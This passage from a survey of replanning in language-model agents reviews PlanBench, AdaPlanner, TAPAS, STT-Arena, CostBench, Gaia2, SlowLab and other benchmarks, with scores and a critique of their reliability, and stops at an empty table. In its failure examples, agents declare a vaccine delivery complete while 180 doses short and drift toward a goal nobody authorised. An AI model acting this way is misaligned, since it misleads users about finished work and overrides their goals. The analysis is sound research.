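For a language-model agent, reconsidering a plan usually means another call to the model, so revising less often saves tokens. Chen and colleagues found that full plans with occasional revisions did this without losing accuracy when tools behaved predictably. A few lines of code can also reduce calls by comparing each observation with the plan's prediction and calling the model only when the two differ.

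### PlanBench's replanning test

The replanning test in PlanBench uses almost the same situation as the three-block example. Valmeekam and colleagues run the first part of a valid plan and stop at a random point where the hand is holding a block. They then place that block on another random clear block, leaving the hand empty. The prompt contains the original problem and plan, the last action completed, and a list of the facts that unexpectedly became true or false. It also includes a solved example of the same kind. An answer is correct if it reaches the goal from the changed state.

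| Blocksworld test | InstructGPT-3 (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| New plan for a new problem | 41 of 600 (6.8%) | 206 of 600 (34.3%) |
| Replanning after a change | 40 of 600 (6.6%) | 289 of 600 (48.1%) |

The prompt announced the change and listed its effects, so the test covers only the steps after detection. A model with a perfect score could still overlook an unannounced change. Benchmarks that include such changes expose this failure.

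The test is also easier than it looks. Unstacking the displaced block always restores the earlier state, after which the rest of the old plan works. Because the prompt includes that plan, a program could score 100% by writing one new action and copying the remaining steps. The solved example uses this method. GPT-4's 48.1% is therefore a weak result, although it is higher than its score on new problems.

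In the printed example, the displaced block happened to land where the goal required it. GPT-4 correctly answered that no further actions were needed, whereas the copying rule would have added two. It is unclear how often the random changes in the other problems helped in this way.

The Logistics version gives the model less opportunity to copy. A package disappears from a truck or an aeroplane and reappears at a random location other than its destination, so a vehicle may have to go back for it. Valmeekam and colleagues published no replanning scores for Logistics.

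### Adding feedback to the prompt

In practice, an agent has to get its information about changes from somewhere. *Inner Monologue* (2022) describes a simple method for robots, which is to turn feedback into text and add it to the prompt:

```
prompt = examples + instruction
loop:
    action = model(prompt)
    if action is "done": stop
    the robot attempts the action
    prompt = prompt + action + feedback
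```

The feedback can be a report of whether the last action succeeded, a list of the objects in view, or an answer from a person. If the robot reaches for a can and misses, the failure report is added to the prompt, and the model can choose to try again. As in ReAct, there is no separate replanning stage.

Feedback helped real robots succeed much more often. Across 120 evaluations, a kitchen robot succeeded in 60.4% of cases with feedback, compared with 30.8% for SayCan, an earlier system in which the model received no report of whether its actions had worked. In a second experiment, where a robot arm rearranged objects on a table, feedback raised the success rate from 20% to 90%.

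These robots still depended on accurate reports. A false report of failure made the robot repeat a completed action, and after a false report of success the model planned as if the action had worked. In some of the experiments, people or specially written programs supplied the descriptions of the scene, so the results don't show that a robot could have detected every relevant change itself. The model also sometimes ignored the feedback and chose actions involving objects that weren't there.

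### Plans with built-in checks

Choosing one action at a time can fix an immediate problem without fixing the plan behind it. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaPlanner*, instead had the model write out a complete plan and revise all of it when something went wrong. The plan is a Python function with numbered steps. Each step ends with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a particular condition is false. The main loop works like this:

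```
plan = model(task)
start = 1
loop:
    run the plan from step number start
    if every assertion holds: stop
    report = position, object in hand, last three actions and results
    plan, start = model(task, plan, report)
```

In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put clean lettuce on a dining table. Under the first plan, the agent finds lettuce and tries to wash it without first picking it up and going to the sink. The washing fails, and the assertion at the end of step 3 stops the program. The report shows that the agent is in the wrong place with nothing in its hand. The model rewrites step 3 so that the agent takes the lettuce, and it adds a step for washing the lettuce at the sink. It then sets the program to resume at step 3. Because the program has kept its variables, the agent doesn't have to search for the lettuce again.

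Sun and colleagues call this out-of-plan refinement. In-plan refinement is for observations that match the plan but contain a detail the program needs. For example, when the agent sees a knife, a lettuce and a soap bottle on a counter, a line in the plan calls the model to extract the lettuce's label, and the plan stays the same.

The table shows success rates on 134 ALFWorld tasks. Reflexion's score in the first column also relied on a GPT-3.5 model to write its notes.

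| Method | GPT-3 (2022 version) | GPT-3.5 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.9% | 47.8% |
| Reflexion | 88.1% | 53.0% |
| AdaPlanner | 91.8% | 80.6% |

Unlike Reflexion, AdaPlanner revised its plan without restarting the task. On nine MiniWoB++ tasks that involve using a computer, such as filling in forms, and that return feedback, AdaPlanner scored 91.1%, compared with 81.6% for a method that corrected only the next action.

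Success rates rose as Sun and colleagues allowed more revisions, but it is hard to tell how much of their system's performance came from replanning. When they had GPT-3.5 write its plans in ordinary language instead of code, its ALFWorld score fell from 81% to 46%, slightly below ReAct's. Writing the plan as a program seems to have been at least as important as revising it.

ALFWorld also changes only when the agent acts, so the failed assertions came from errors in the plan or wrong guesses about where objects were. Assertions would detect some outside changes, but only those that affect a condition the model included. In the three-block problem, a check that the hand holds B would pass immediately after the agent picked up B. If someone then moved B, the program would keep running until an action failed or the next assertion stopped it.

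### Revising the formal model

A new plan won't help if the description of the actions is wrong or incomplete. *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (Babu, Schillinger and Asfour, 2025) presents TAPAS, a system that can also revise that description. One language-model agent defines the facts and actions of the planning problem, a second then describes the initial state, and a third writes the goal. A classical planner then searches for a plan.

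The later agents have tools for requesting changes to the earlier agents' work. For example, if the user wants the blue block on the red one but the domain has no facts about colour, the goal agent requests a colour property. The first agent then adds it to the domain, and the second agent asks the user what colour each block is. The first agent can also refuse a request, as it did when another agent wrongly reported that a fact was missing.

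Some goals require a change to the actions themselves. When the user asked for a tower in which each block rests on a larger one, TAPAS gave every block a size and added a third condition to the stack action:

```
Before: (and (holding ?b1) (clear ?b2))
After:  (and (holding ?b1) (clear ?b2)
             (< (size ?b1) (size ?b2)))
```

The planner could then no longer put a large block on a small one, even as a temporary measure. Babu and colleagues tested four kinds of addition with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using five problems for each:

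| Domain | What the goal added | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Colour | 100% |
| Blocksworld | Size, with a new rule for stacking | 90% |
| Gripper | Battery level, with a cost for each action | 100% |
| Floor Tile | Battery level, with a cost for each action | 70% |

Most of the failures in Floor Tile occurred because an agent assumed a starting battery level when it should have asked the user.

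These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about replanning during a task, because every new requirement arrived before the planner started. If the goal hasn't been met when the robot finishes, a validator agent in TAPAS sends corrected instructions to the agent that controls the robot. It doesn't send the problem back to the planner, a step that Babu and colleagues leave to future work. If a robot discovered halfway through a job that it could no longer lift heavy blocks, TAPAS would have no established way to add that to the formal model and plan again.

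### Planning on assumptions

A plan can also fail because the agent assumed something that was false from the start. In an unfamiliar building, an agent can plan only as far as it can see, or it can assume a layout, plan the whole route and replan when it runs into an unexpected wall. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compares these approaches. The two approaches closely resemble caution and boldness in Tileworld, except that here the map is hidden and doesn't change.

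The two versions differed mainly in their prompts. The conservative prompt told the model not to assume anything and to choose an achievable subgoal, such as entering an unexplored room, if it couldn't yet plan all the way to the goal. The assumption-making prompt, which Huang and colleagues call aggressive, told the model to infer any missing information and write a complete plan. In both versions, the model received an error message after attempting an impossible action and continued from where it was.

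In one set of 100 problems, the agent had to fetch a coin from a known room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. In a third condition, the assumption-making agent also received statistics about the layouts, for example that room 2 was directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The table gives the average number of failed attempts per problem, followed by the average number of model calls. A failed attempt normally ended with an impossible action.

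| Model | Observed facts only | With assumptions | With assumptions and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 failed, 4.23 calls | 3.10 failed, 4.09 calls | 1.47 failed, 2.47 calls |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 failed, 4.43 calls | 2.69 failed, 3.68 calls | 1.51 failed, 2.51 calls |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 failed, 4.45 calls | 2.61 failed, 3.61 calls | 1.62 failed, 2.62 calls |

All three models solved at least 99 of the 100 problems in every condition, so they could recover from a wrong guess. The problems weren't hard, since a simple search program that guessed the missing connections also solved them all, in about six attempts on average. Without statistics, making assumptions led to around three failed attempts per problem and saved less than one call. With statistics, it saved about 40% of the calls but still caused far more failures than the conservative approach. The differences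 in calls and failures both grew on longer routes.

Assumptions based on common sense had much the same effect as those based on statistics. In a modified version of ALFWorld with five rooms, the model had to guess where household objects were likely to be. DeepSeek-Flash solved 98% of these problems with assumptions and 100% without them. The assumptions reduced its average number of calls from 5.69 to 3.81 but raised its failed attempts from 1.33 to 2.83.

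Huang and colleagues also had the models write PDDL for a classical planner, which exposed two errors that matter for replanning in general. The first was an out-of-date starting point. DeepSeek-Flash, working conservatively, averaged 1.59 failed attempts per coin problem, and 1.52 of them happened because its problem file put the agent in the wrong room, typically because it had copied the original location instead of updating it. The planner therefore solved ⟨D, I, G⟩ instead of ⟨D, s′, G⟩.

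The second problem was that models relied too much on the statistics. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes wrote a likely connection back into the file after the agent had already found that it didn't exist. Failures that contradicted known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem when the model had the statistics. Translating the ALFWorld problems into PDDL was much less reliable than planning directly. Qwen3.8-27B solved 26% to 30% of them through translation, compared with 100% when it wrote the plans itself.

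A mixed strategy reduced failures while keeping most of the savings. The agent began with assumptions and switched to the conservative prompt after a set number of failed attempts. When the models planned directly and had the statistics, they made about one failed attempt and 2.7 to 3.0 calls per problem. Huang and colleagues recommend making assumptions when reliable background knowledge is available and mistakes are easy to undo, as on a familiar website, and planning conservatively when mistakes have serious consequences, as in a laboratory.

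That advice seems sensible, but the experiments favoured guessing more than many real tasks would. An impossible action left the world unchanged, so a failed attempt required little more than another call. The statistics were also correct, because Huang and colleagues had calculated them from the test problems. The fixed map helped the conservative agents too, since a door they had seen open always stayed open. In a building where people lock doors and move furniture, a plan based only on observed facts can fail because some of those facts are out of date.

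## Benchmarks in which the environment changes during the task

In most of the experiments so far, the environment changed only when the agent acted. Since 2025, several research groups have built benchmarks in which stock levels, prices, tools or the positions of objects can change while an agent is working. Scores on these benchmarks are difficult to compare because some changes are much harder to handle than others.

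### Four ways in which changes differ

While an agent is trying to book the cheapest train to Edinburgh, someone else may take the last seat, the fare may rise, the booking tool may stop working, or the train may leave. The agent gets an error as soon as it tries to book a sold-out train, but a fare increase causes no error, so the agent may buy a ticket that is no longer the cheapest.

It also matters whether anyone tells the agent about the change. Noticing the change is the first of the five steps in replanning, and an agent that is told can skip it. Otherwise, the agent has to look again at something it has already checked, and it may have no obvious reason to do so.

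Some changes make the task impossible. For example, if every train fills up, the agent should report this instead of retrying the same booking. A benchmark needs both solvable and impossible tasks to test this, since an agent that always gave up would get every impossible task right.

In most benchmarks, the simulated world pauses while the model reasons, so the model can deliberate at length without penalty. If the world keeps running, even a good plan can be out of date by the time the model finishes it, for example because the train it relies on has already left.

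The table compares the main benchmarks on these points, with PlanBench's replanning test for reference.

| Benchmark | What changes | Is the agent told? | Can it still do the task? | Does waiting have a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (replanning) | The position of one block or package | Yes, in full | Yes | No |
| STT-Arena | Facts, rules and available tools | No | Yes in 197 tasks, no in 30 | No |
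| CostBench | Tool prices, available tools, the user's preferences | Only about banned tools and new preferences | Yes | No |
| Gaia2 | Messages, events and, in some tasks, tool behaviour | Usually, through notifications | Usually, though some requests need clarification | Yes |
| Real-Time Reasoning Gym | Positions of cars, food and a partner | It sees the new state when it next looks | Yes, but opportunities pass | Yes |
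| SlowLab | Growing crops and the weather | Only if it requests readings | Yes, but it can't revise a planted crop | Reasoning is free, but idle space uses up the year |
| EvoHarnessBench | Tools, skills and specialist agents, added between stages | Yes, it receives the current list | Yes | No |

### STT-Arena

Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, built 227 tasks around changes that nobody announces. Each task takes place in a small simulated organisation, such as a delivery service for refrigerated medicines, which exists as a Python program. The agent reads and changes the program's state through tools. The program also contains hidden triggers, each with a condition c and an effect e. If s is the current state and x is the current time and place, then

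when c(s, x) = 1, the state becomes e(s).

In one example, the agent has to deliver insulin to a clinic. It creates a shipment, looks up the clinic's opening hours, assigns a refrigerated vehicle, plans a route and sends the vehicle off. Once the vehicle is on its way, the trigger shortens the clinic's hours and brings the delivery deadline forward. The agent can discover this by looking up the hours again. It then has to cancel the first delivery and send the insulin by a faster vehicle on a direct route.

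The changes fall into nine types, which depend on time, place or both:

| Depends on | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Window expiry | A hotel reservation times out while the agent is still planning |
| Time | Priority reorder | An airline moves a flight forward, so the planned transfer no longer works |
| Time | Quota reset | Promotional tickets expire at midnight |
| Place | Site mismatch | A reserved vehicle has moved to another depot |
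| Place | Dependency block | A warehouse lockdown stops all later deliveries |
| Place | Route restriction | New customs rules close a border crossing |
| Both | Resource shift | Peak demand draws cars away from residential areas |
| Both | Failure cascade | An outage at a hub disrupts stock in regional warehouses |
| Both | Handoff failure | A medical sample misses its transfer because of clock drift |

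The tasks also have four levels of difficulty. Each of the 71 easy tasks contains one visible conflict and needs at most one corrective action. The 67 medium tasks require replanning over two or three steps. In the 59 hard tasks, one problem can cause others, so the agent may have to revise the whole plan. The remaining 30 tasks have no valid plan, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user.

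For solvable tasks, short programs check the final state, for example whether the insulin arrived before the deadline, and don't require any particular sequence of actions. For impossible tasks, a language model reads the whole run and judges whether the agent recognised the problem and reported it. The same model also plays the user, who answers questions but doesn't volunteer information.

Hui and colleagues ran each model three times, with up to 50 turns per task. These are some of the results:

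| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.7% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 5.1% |

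Claude Opus 4.6 led with 35.39%, less than one percentage point ahead of GPT-5.4. The leading models failed most of the easy tasks, even though these need only one correction. A program that declared every task impossible would score 13.2%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-mini.

Hui and colleagues gave three models up to eight attempts at each task. The extra attempts helped, but even the best model solved fewer than half of the tasks. If every attempt at every task had an independent 35% chance of success, a model would solve about 97% of the tasks within eight attempts. The models must therefore have failed some tasks consistently rather than by chance.

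Models consistently handled some types of change better than others. They coped fairly well with expired time windows, vehicles at the wrong site and shifts in resources, but did badly when they had to reorder priorities, respect a new route restriction or deal with failures that spread. An expired reservation may only need to be replaced, whereas a hub outage can invalidate several later steps at once.

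To measure the effect of the triggers, Hui and colleagues also tested four models on static versions of the tasks, with the triggers removed and the checklists rewritten to match. All four scored higher than on the original benchmark, and their ranking changed substantially. A good score on static tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will adapt. The difference in scores is firmer evidence than the change in ranking, because small differences between models can easily reverse by chance and the two versions used different checklists.

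### Three ways of failing to adapt

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found common faults in three steps, which were noticing a change, finding its cause and verifying the new plan.

The first fault is acting on an outdated view of the world. In the printed example, an agent has to make sure that irrigation of a field starts at 07:00 through valves V1, V2 and V3:

1. The agent checks the field and finds that only V3 serves it and that V3 is already open.
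2. It assumes that an irrigation schedule exists and asks for one called "SCHED_C". The tool reports that there is no such schedule.
3. It tries more than 20 other names, such as "C_0700" and "farm7_c", and gets the same answer each time.
4. It gives up the search, assigns V1 and V2 to the field, and closes V2 and V3 to prepare for the start.

The agent should have considered that there was no schedule and created one. But nothing in this trace changes after the agent starts, so its belief was probably wrong from the beginning rather than outdated. The main text also describes the case differently, as an agent retrying a blocked route. The trace is good evidence that models keep acting on their assumptions, but it doesn't show a model failing to notice a change.

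The second fault is misreading the cause of a failure. An agent is booking a flight from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule requires a transit visa for holders of the user's passport. The booking tool replies that the passenger is ineligible for the route. The agent treats this as a formatting problem and tries the passenger number as "P-42" and "0042" instead of "P-0042". It then confirms that the flight still has seats, concludes that the error was temporary and tries again. Finally, it chooses a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applies, although a stop in Istanbul or Doha would have worked.

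Repeating a failed tool call may work if the tool timed out, but not if its rules have changed. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests how agents handle both cases by giving them tools with hidden rules, random failures and rules that shift during the session. Agents struggled to use what they had already learned to work out the new rules. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found a similar problem in command-line agents. They changed something that a successful run had relied on, such as the location of a resource, while keeping the goal the same and the task solvable. Agents often saw evidence of the change but failed to diagnose its cause and revise their approach.

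The third fault is stopping before checking that the new plan has achieved the goal. An agent has to deliver 500 vaccine doses to a clinic by 15:00. It reserves all 500 at one warehouse and sends a vehicle, but the warehouse's refrigeration fails, so the doses are quarantined and the delivery is cancelled. The agent correctly turns to a second warehouse and sends its 320 doses. The tool reports success and the agent declares the task complete, although the clinic is still 180 doses short and a third warehouse has 200. The agent would have found the shortfall by comparing the quantity sent with the quantity ordered.

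### Training aimed at these faults

Hui and colleagues then tried to correct the faults in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, through training. They collected 2,212 successful runs on similar tasks and had a language model edit them. The editing model replaced blind retries with steps that diagnosed the failure, made the agent check the state again after a change, and added a final check against all the requirements. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the edited runs, then used reinforcement learning on further tasks.

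The trained model scored 25.11% after imitation alone and 27.17% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. In the table, the column for solvable tasks is the average of the easy, medium and hard scores, weighted by the number of tasks at each level.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Solvable | Impossible | Overall | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
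| Trained on unedited runs | 19.5% | 47.0% | 23.1% | 32.7 |
| Trained on edited runs | 19.6% | 61.1% | 25.1% | 15.3 |
| Edited runs, then reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.2% | not reported |

Training doubled the model's score on solvable tasks, but the editing changed that score by only 0.1 percentage points. Fresh observations and final checks should have helped most on these tasks. The editing was still useful because it halved the number of tool calls and helped the model recognise impossible tasks. The model wasn't simply giving up more often, since it still solved as many of the solvable tasks.

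The trained model beat several much larger open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 26.3%. The five large closed models in the comparison all scored higher than the trained model, from 31.4% to 35.4%, although the paper's abstract states that it outperforms frontier models. The training tasks came from the same automatic process as the benchmark, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the benchmark's style. A test on a different benchmark would show how much of the improvement carries over.

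### Prices that change without warning

In STT-Arena, a change usually blocks the old plan. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) also covers changes that leave the old plan workable but too expensive. Agents do travel-planning tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that fits the user's preferences, through a fixed series of steps. Each step has its own tool, and composite tools perform several consecutive steps at once. Every tool has a price, and the agent has to finish as cheaply as possible.

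Suppose a task has three steps that cost 20, 18 and 22, and a composite tool does the last two for 36. The cheapest plan is to do the first step and then use the composite tool, for a total of 56. If the price of the composite tool rises to 45 after the first step, the agent should do the last two steps separately for 40. An agent that overlooks the new price will still finish the task, but it will pay 5 more than necessary.

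With n steps and a composite tool for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to reach the goal, or 15 for five steps and 127 for eight. When nothing changed during the task, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 83.7% to 35.2%. Models that compared more of the possible sequences did better, so searching through them accounted for much of the difficulty.

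Qian and colleagues then introduced four kinds of change, all of which left the goal reachable. The agent received notice of tool bans and changes in the user's preferences, but not of new prices or the removal of composite tools. New prices lowered scores the most, by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and almost 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bans lowered both models' scores by only about 5 to 10 points, even though they altered the cheapest sequence more than new prices did. In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in only 34.91% of tasks.

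Qian and colleagues suggest that unannounced changes are harder because the agent has to notice them first. That is plausible, but new prices also require the agent to compare all the remaining sequences again, whereas a ban mainly rules some out. Announcing the new prices in half of the runs would distinguish between the two explanations. A lack of notice alone doesn't make a change difficult. Removing composite tools without notice had no consistent effect, probably because it left fewer sequences to compare.

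These scores also count any departure from the best sequence as a failure, even if the alternative is only slightly worse. They measure whether an agent follows the best plan, not whether it completes the task.

### When the clock keeps running

An agent in STT-Arena or CostBench can reason up to its token limit without missing any events. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), however, agents use a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools, and its clock advances while the model writes. Meanwhile, friends reply to messages, orders change and appointments come closer. The harness adds notifications of important events to the prompt before each model call.

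People wrote 800 scenarios to test five abilities, and variations on some of these bring the total to 1,120. In an adaptability task, the agent schedules a property viewing for the user and a friend, and has to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. In a time task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and orders one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The instruction for the adaptability task includes a warning that the plan may change, so the change is easier to handle than a hidden trigger in STT-Arena.

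| Model | Carrying out instructions | Adaptability | Time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 25.8% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning did best overall but failed every time-sensitive task. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during the model's output, its score on these tasks rose to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow answers caused many of the failures, but about two thirds of GPT-5's attempts still failed without the delay. Some scenarios also required several actions within a short period, which a harness that makes one tool call at a time can't always complete.

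Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, studied the same trade-off in Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games. The agent crosses a road, steers a snake towards food that soon disappears, or cooks with a partner who acts independently. After the model has produced a fixed number of tokens, the game moves on. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default one, such as continuing in the same direction. The loop looks like this:

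```
while the game is running:
    observe the current state
    reason until the token limit
    action = the agent's choice, or the default if there is none
    advance the game by one step
```

Wen and colleagues compared three designs. A reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose an action at every step. A planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which could reason through several steps of the game before producing a plan. Their own design, AgileThinker, ran both models at once, so that V3 could choose actions based on the latest state and whatever R1 had written so far while R1 kept planning.

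The next table gives scores on medium difficulty, averaged over the three games, where 1 is the best score that any run achieved.

| Tokens per game step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In one snake game, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent foresaw the trap, but it was still reasoning about the first step when the game reached the third. It then followed a plan for a position the snake had already left and hit a wall. This crash is a clearer case of acting on an outdated state than the irrigation example. AgileThinker combined the warning about the trap with the snake's current position and went for safer food.

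Two models running at once use more computing power than one, which could account for some of AgileThinker's advantage. But the advantage persisted when the two models had to share a limited output speed. The exact scores depend heavily on output speed, because a faster service would let the same model reason more between steps. In a test with a real clock, 8,000 tokens took about six minutes, so the "fast" setting in the table is still very slow for driving or cooking.

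### Experiments that take half a year

Slow changes cause a different problem, because an agent can have plenty of time to react and still not do so. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), agents ran four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. At the start of each crop, which took 180 days, the agent chose settings such as temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of artificial light. After that, it could only let the crop grow or destroy it. At the end of the year, the agent recommended one set of settings, which a program scored in weather the agent had not seen.

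Ding and Feng tested three low-cost models from 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, on 48 sites. Each run split into two branches after the first planting. In one branch the agent could read sensors while crops grew, and in the other it saw only the totals at harvest. The agent could have made good use of the readings by leaving some compartments empty at first and planting them in mid-season with better settings.

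The models hardly ever did this. In 94% to 100% of the branches with sensor readings, depending on the model, the agent planted its next crop only after the first batch had finished, so the readings could not affect what it planted. Only one of these 288 branches included a decision to stop a crop early. DeepSeek gave a typical reason on day 150 of one run, when it wanted to let the crops finish so that their totals would become available.

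The readings may not have been very useful, though. A conventional optimisation program did plant two compartments in mid-season, using predictions based on the readings, but it gained nothing from them either. It scored 33.6 euros per square metre with readings and 34.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The three models scored between 28.0 and 29.6 with readings, close to the 29.3 that a standard grower's setting achieved without any experiments.

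The program's lead of about 4 to 6 euros must therefore have had another cause. The program started from the standard setting and had been tuned on other sites, while the models had to choose their own starting points. SlowLab shows that these models planned their experiments in rigid batches, but it does not show that more flexible replanning would have improved their results.

### When the tools themselves change

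Agents that work for months will also encounter new tools. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small set of tools, adds more in stages, and tests agents at each stage on tasks from that stage and earlier ones. It does the same with skills (written procedures that an agent can look up) and with specialist agents that a lead agent can delegate work to. Nothing changes during any of its 802 tasks and no tool ever disappears, so the benchmark measures whether an agent can still find the right tool in a longer list. It doesn't test whether the agent can replan after losing a tool.

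Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% when more tools were added, 13.8% when more skills were added and 46.4% when more specialist agents were added, according to an overview in the paper. The project website, Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench*, gives the largest drop as 34.7%, also for specialist agents. These are relative changes in very low scores. In one of the two sets of tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 passed only 4.2% of 63 tasks with the full pool of specialists, so failing a few more tasks could produce a large percentage drop.

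A longer list of tools wasn't always a disadvantage. On 454 office tasks, a GPT-5 agent passed 30.2% with the full list and 26.0% with only the tools that the benchmark's designers considered necessary for each task. It used almost three times as many tokens with the full list. Some of the extra tools were probably useful in ways the designers had not expected.

An agent can also save notes from earlier tasks, which helped in some cases. With one memory system, the GPT-5 agent passed 38.6% of the office tasks. On a smaller set of 63 varied tasks, most memory systems made no difference or worsened the results. Notes can also go out of date. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tests this more directly by changing some rules between tasks without telling the agent, which must then correct the affected notes and keep the rest. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), the rules that determine the best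 decision can change over a series of similar cases in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing.

### How reliable the scores are

Writing realistic changes is difficult, and most of these benchmarks leave much of the work to programs or language models. A language model wrote the STT-Arena tasks and three people reviewed them, but the printed insulin example still contradicts itself. The original instruction requires delivery before 08:00, the checklist allows it until 10:00, and the clinic closes at noon in one part of the description and at 10:00 in another. The flight example is also odd, because Paris is in the same visa area as Amsterdam, so the passenger would need permission to enter that area anyway. The final tasks may not contain errors like these, but any that remain could cause a sensible agent to fail.

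Using a language model as judge adds another source of error. Froger and colleagues tested two ways of grading Gaia2 against 450 runs that people had labelled. A language model on its own matched the labels 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were successful. Gaia2's main checker compares each action that changes the environment against a reference solution, and uses a language model only for flexible details such as the wording of a message. This checker matched the labels 98% of the time. In STT-Arena, programs check the solvable tasks, but a language model alone scores the impossible ones.

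The judge was Qwen3.5-397B, which also wrote the tasks and played the user. It scored 28.8% when it took the test, so these roles gave it no obvious advantage. The simulated user still affects the results. When Hui and colleagues removed it, all the models they tested did worse. In the insulin example, the user knows about a second delivery entrance with longer hours but mentions it only if the agent asks. A real customer might mention the entrance without being asked, or might not know about it.

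Limits on run length can make an inefficient agent look unable to adapt. STT-Arena allows 50 turns, and the irrigation agent spent more than 20 of them guessing names. The version of Qwen3-4B trained on unedited runs averaged almost 33 tool calls, so some of its runs may have ended before it could recover. Gaia2 allows 200 steps, which makes this less likely.

STT-Arena's scores are also uncertain because it has only 227 tasks. At a score of 35%, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 227), or about 3 percentage points, which is more than the differences between the three leading models. Results for single types of change are even less certain. For example, only 17 tasks involve a route restriction, so each one changes the score for that type by almost 6 points. The published results also appear to contain a copying error. Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-5.4-mini have identical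 scores on all three solvable levels, and those scores match GPT-5.4-mini's overall result but not Qwen's.

All these results also omit the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. The published scores for Gaia2, CostBench and Real-Time Reasoning Gym cover models from 2025 or earlier. STT-Arena includes leading models from early 2026, EvoHarnessBench relies mainly on GPT-5, and SlowLab covers newer models but only cheap ones. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* accepts new submissions, so it is one place to check for newer models' scores.

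## New constraints and changed goals

In the experiments so far, the agent nearly always knew the goal, and the goal stayed the same. But people leave out details and change their minds, and some goals become impossible. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in the centre of Lisbon, rated at least four stars. Four kinds of trouble can follow:

| Case | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
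| Late constraint | The user has a dog, but mentions it only when the agent proposes a hotel that bans pets | Add the constraint and revise the plan |
| Changed goal | The user would now rather stay near the airport | Adopt the new goal and drop work that only served the old one |
| Impossible goal | Every suitable hotel is full | Propose a substitute, or report that the task can't be done |
| Goal drift | After reading many special offers, the agent starts looking for the biggest discount | Return to the user's goal |

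A constraint revealed late was true from the start, so the agent only has to correct its understanding of the problem. When the goal has changed or is impossible, the agent has a reason to replace the goal G with a new goal G′. In goal drift, the agent pursues G′ even though nobody with the authority to change the goal has done so.

### Constraints that come to light late

In *AdaPlanBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. They created constraints by having language models propose ways of doing each task and then ruling out the tools in those plans. If a plan used an iron, a world constraint might be that there is no iron at home, and a user constraint that the user worries about tools that generate high heat. Tasks at the middle difficulty level average about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

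The agent sees none of them at first. Each turn works like this:

1. The agent proposes a plan in words.
2. Language models acting as judges compare the plan with the hidden constraints.
3. A simulated user reveals the constraints that the plan violates, and no others.
4. The agent proposes a new plan.

The run ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, when the turns run out, or when two plans in a row violate only constraints already revealed to the agent.

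A plan can respect every constraint and still be useless. Laying the suit under a pile of books needs no iron and no heat, but it may not remove the wrinkles. Judges therefore also rate each plan from 1 to 5 on whether a household would have the tools, whether the method is physically plausible, whether it would complete the task and whether it is safe. To count as correct, the final plan must satisfy all the constraints and score at least 4 on each of these points. These are some of the results at the middle level:

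| Model | Satisfied all constraints | Correct | Repeated world violations per task | Repeated user violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
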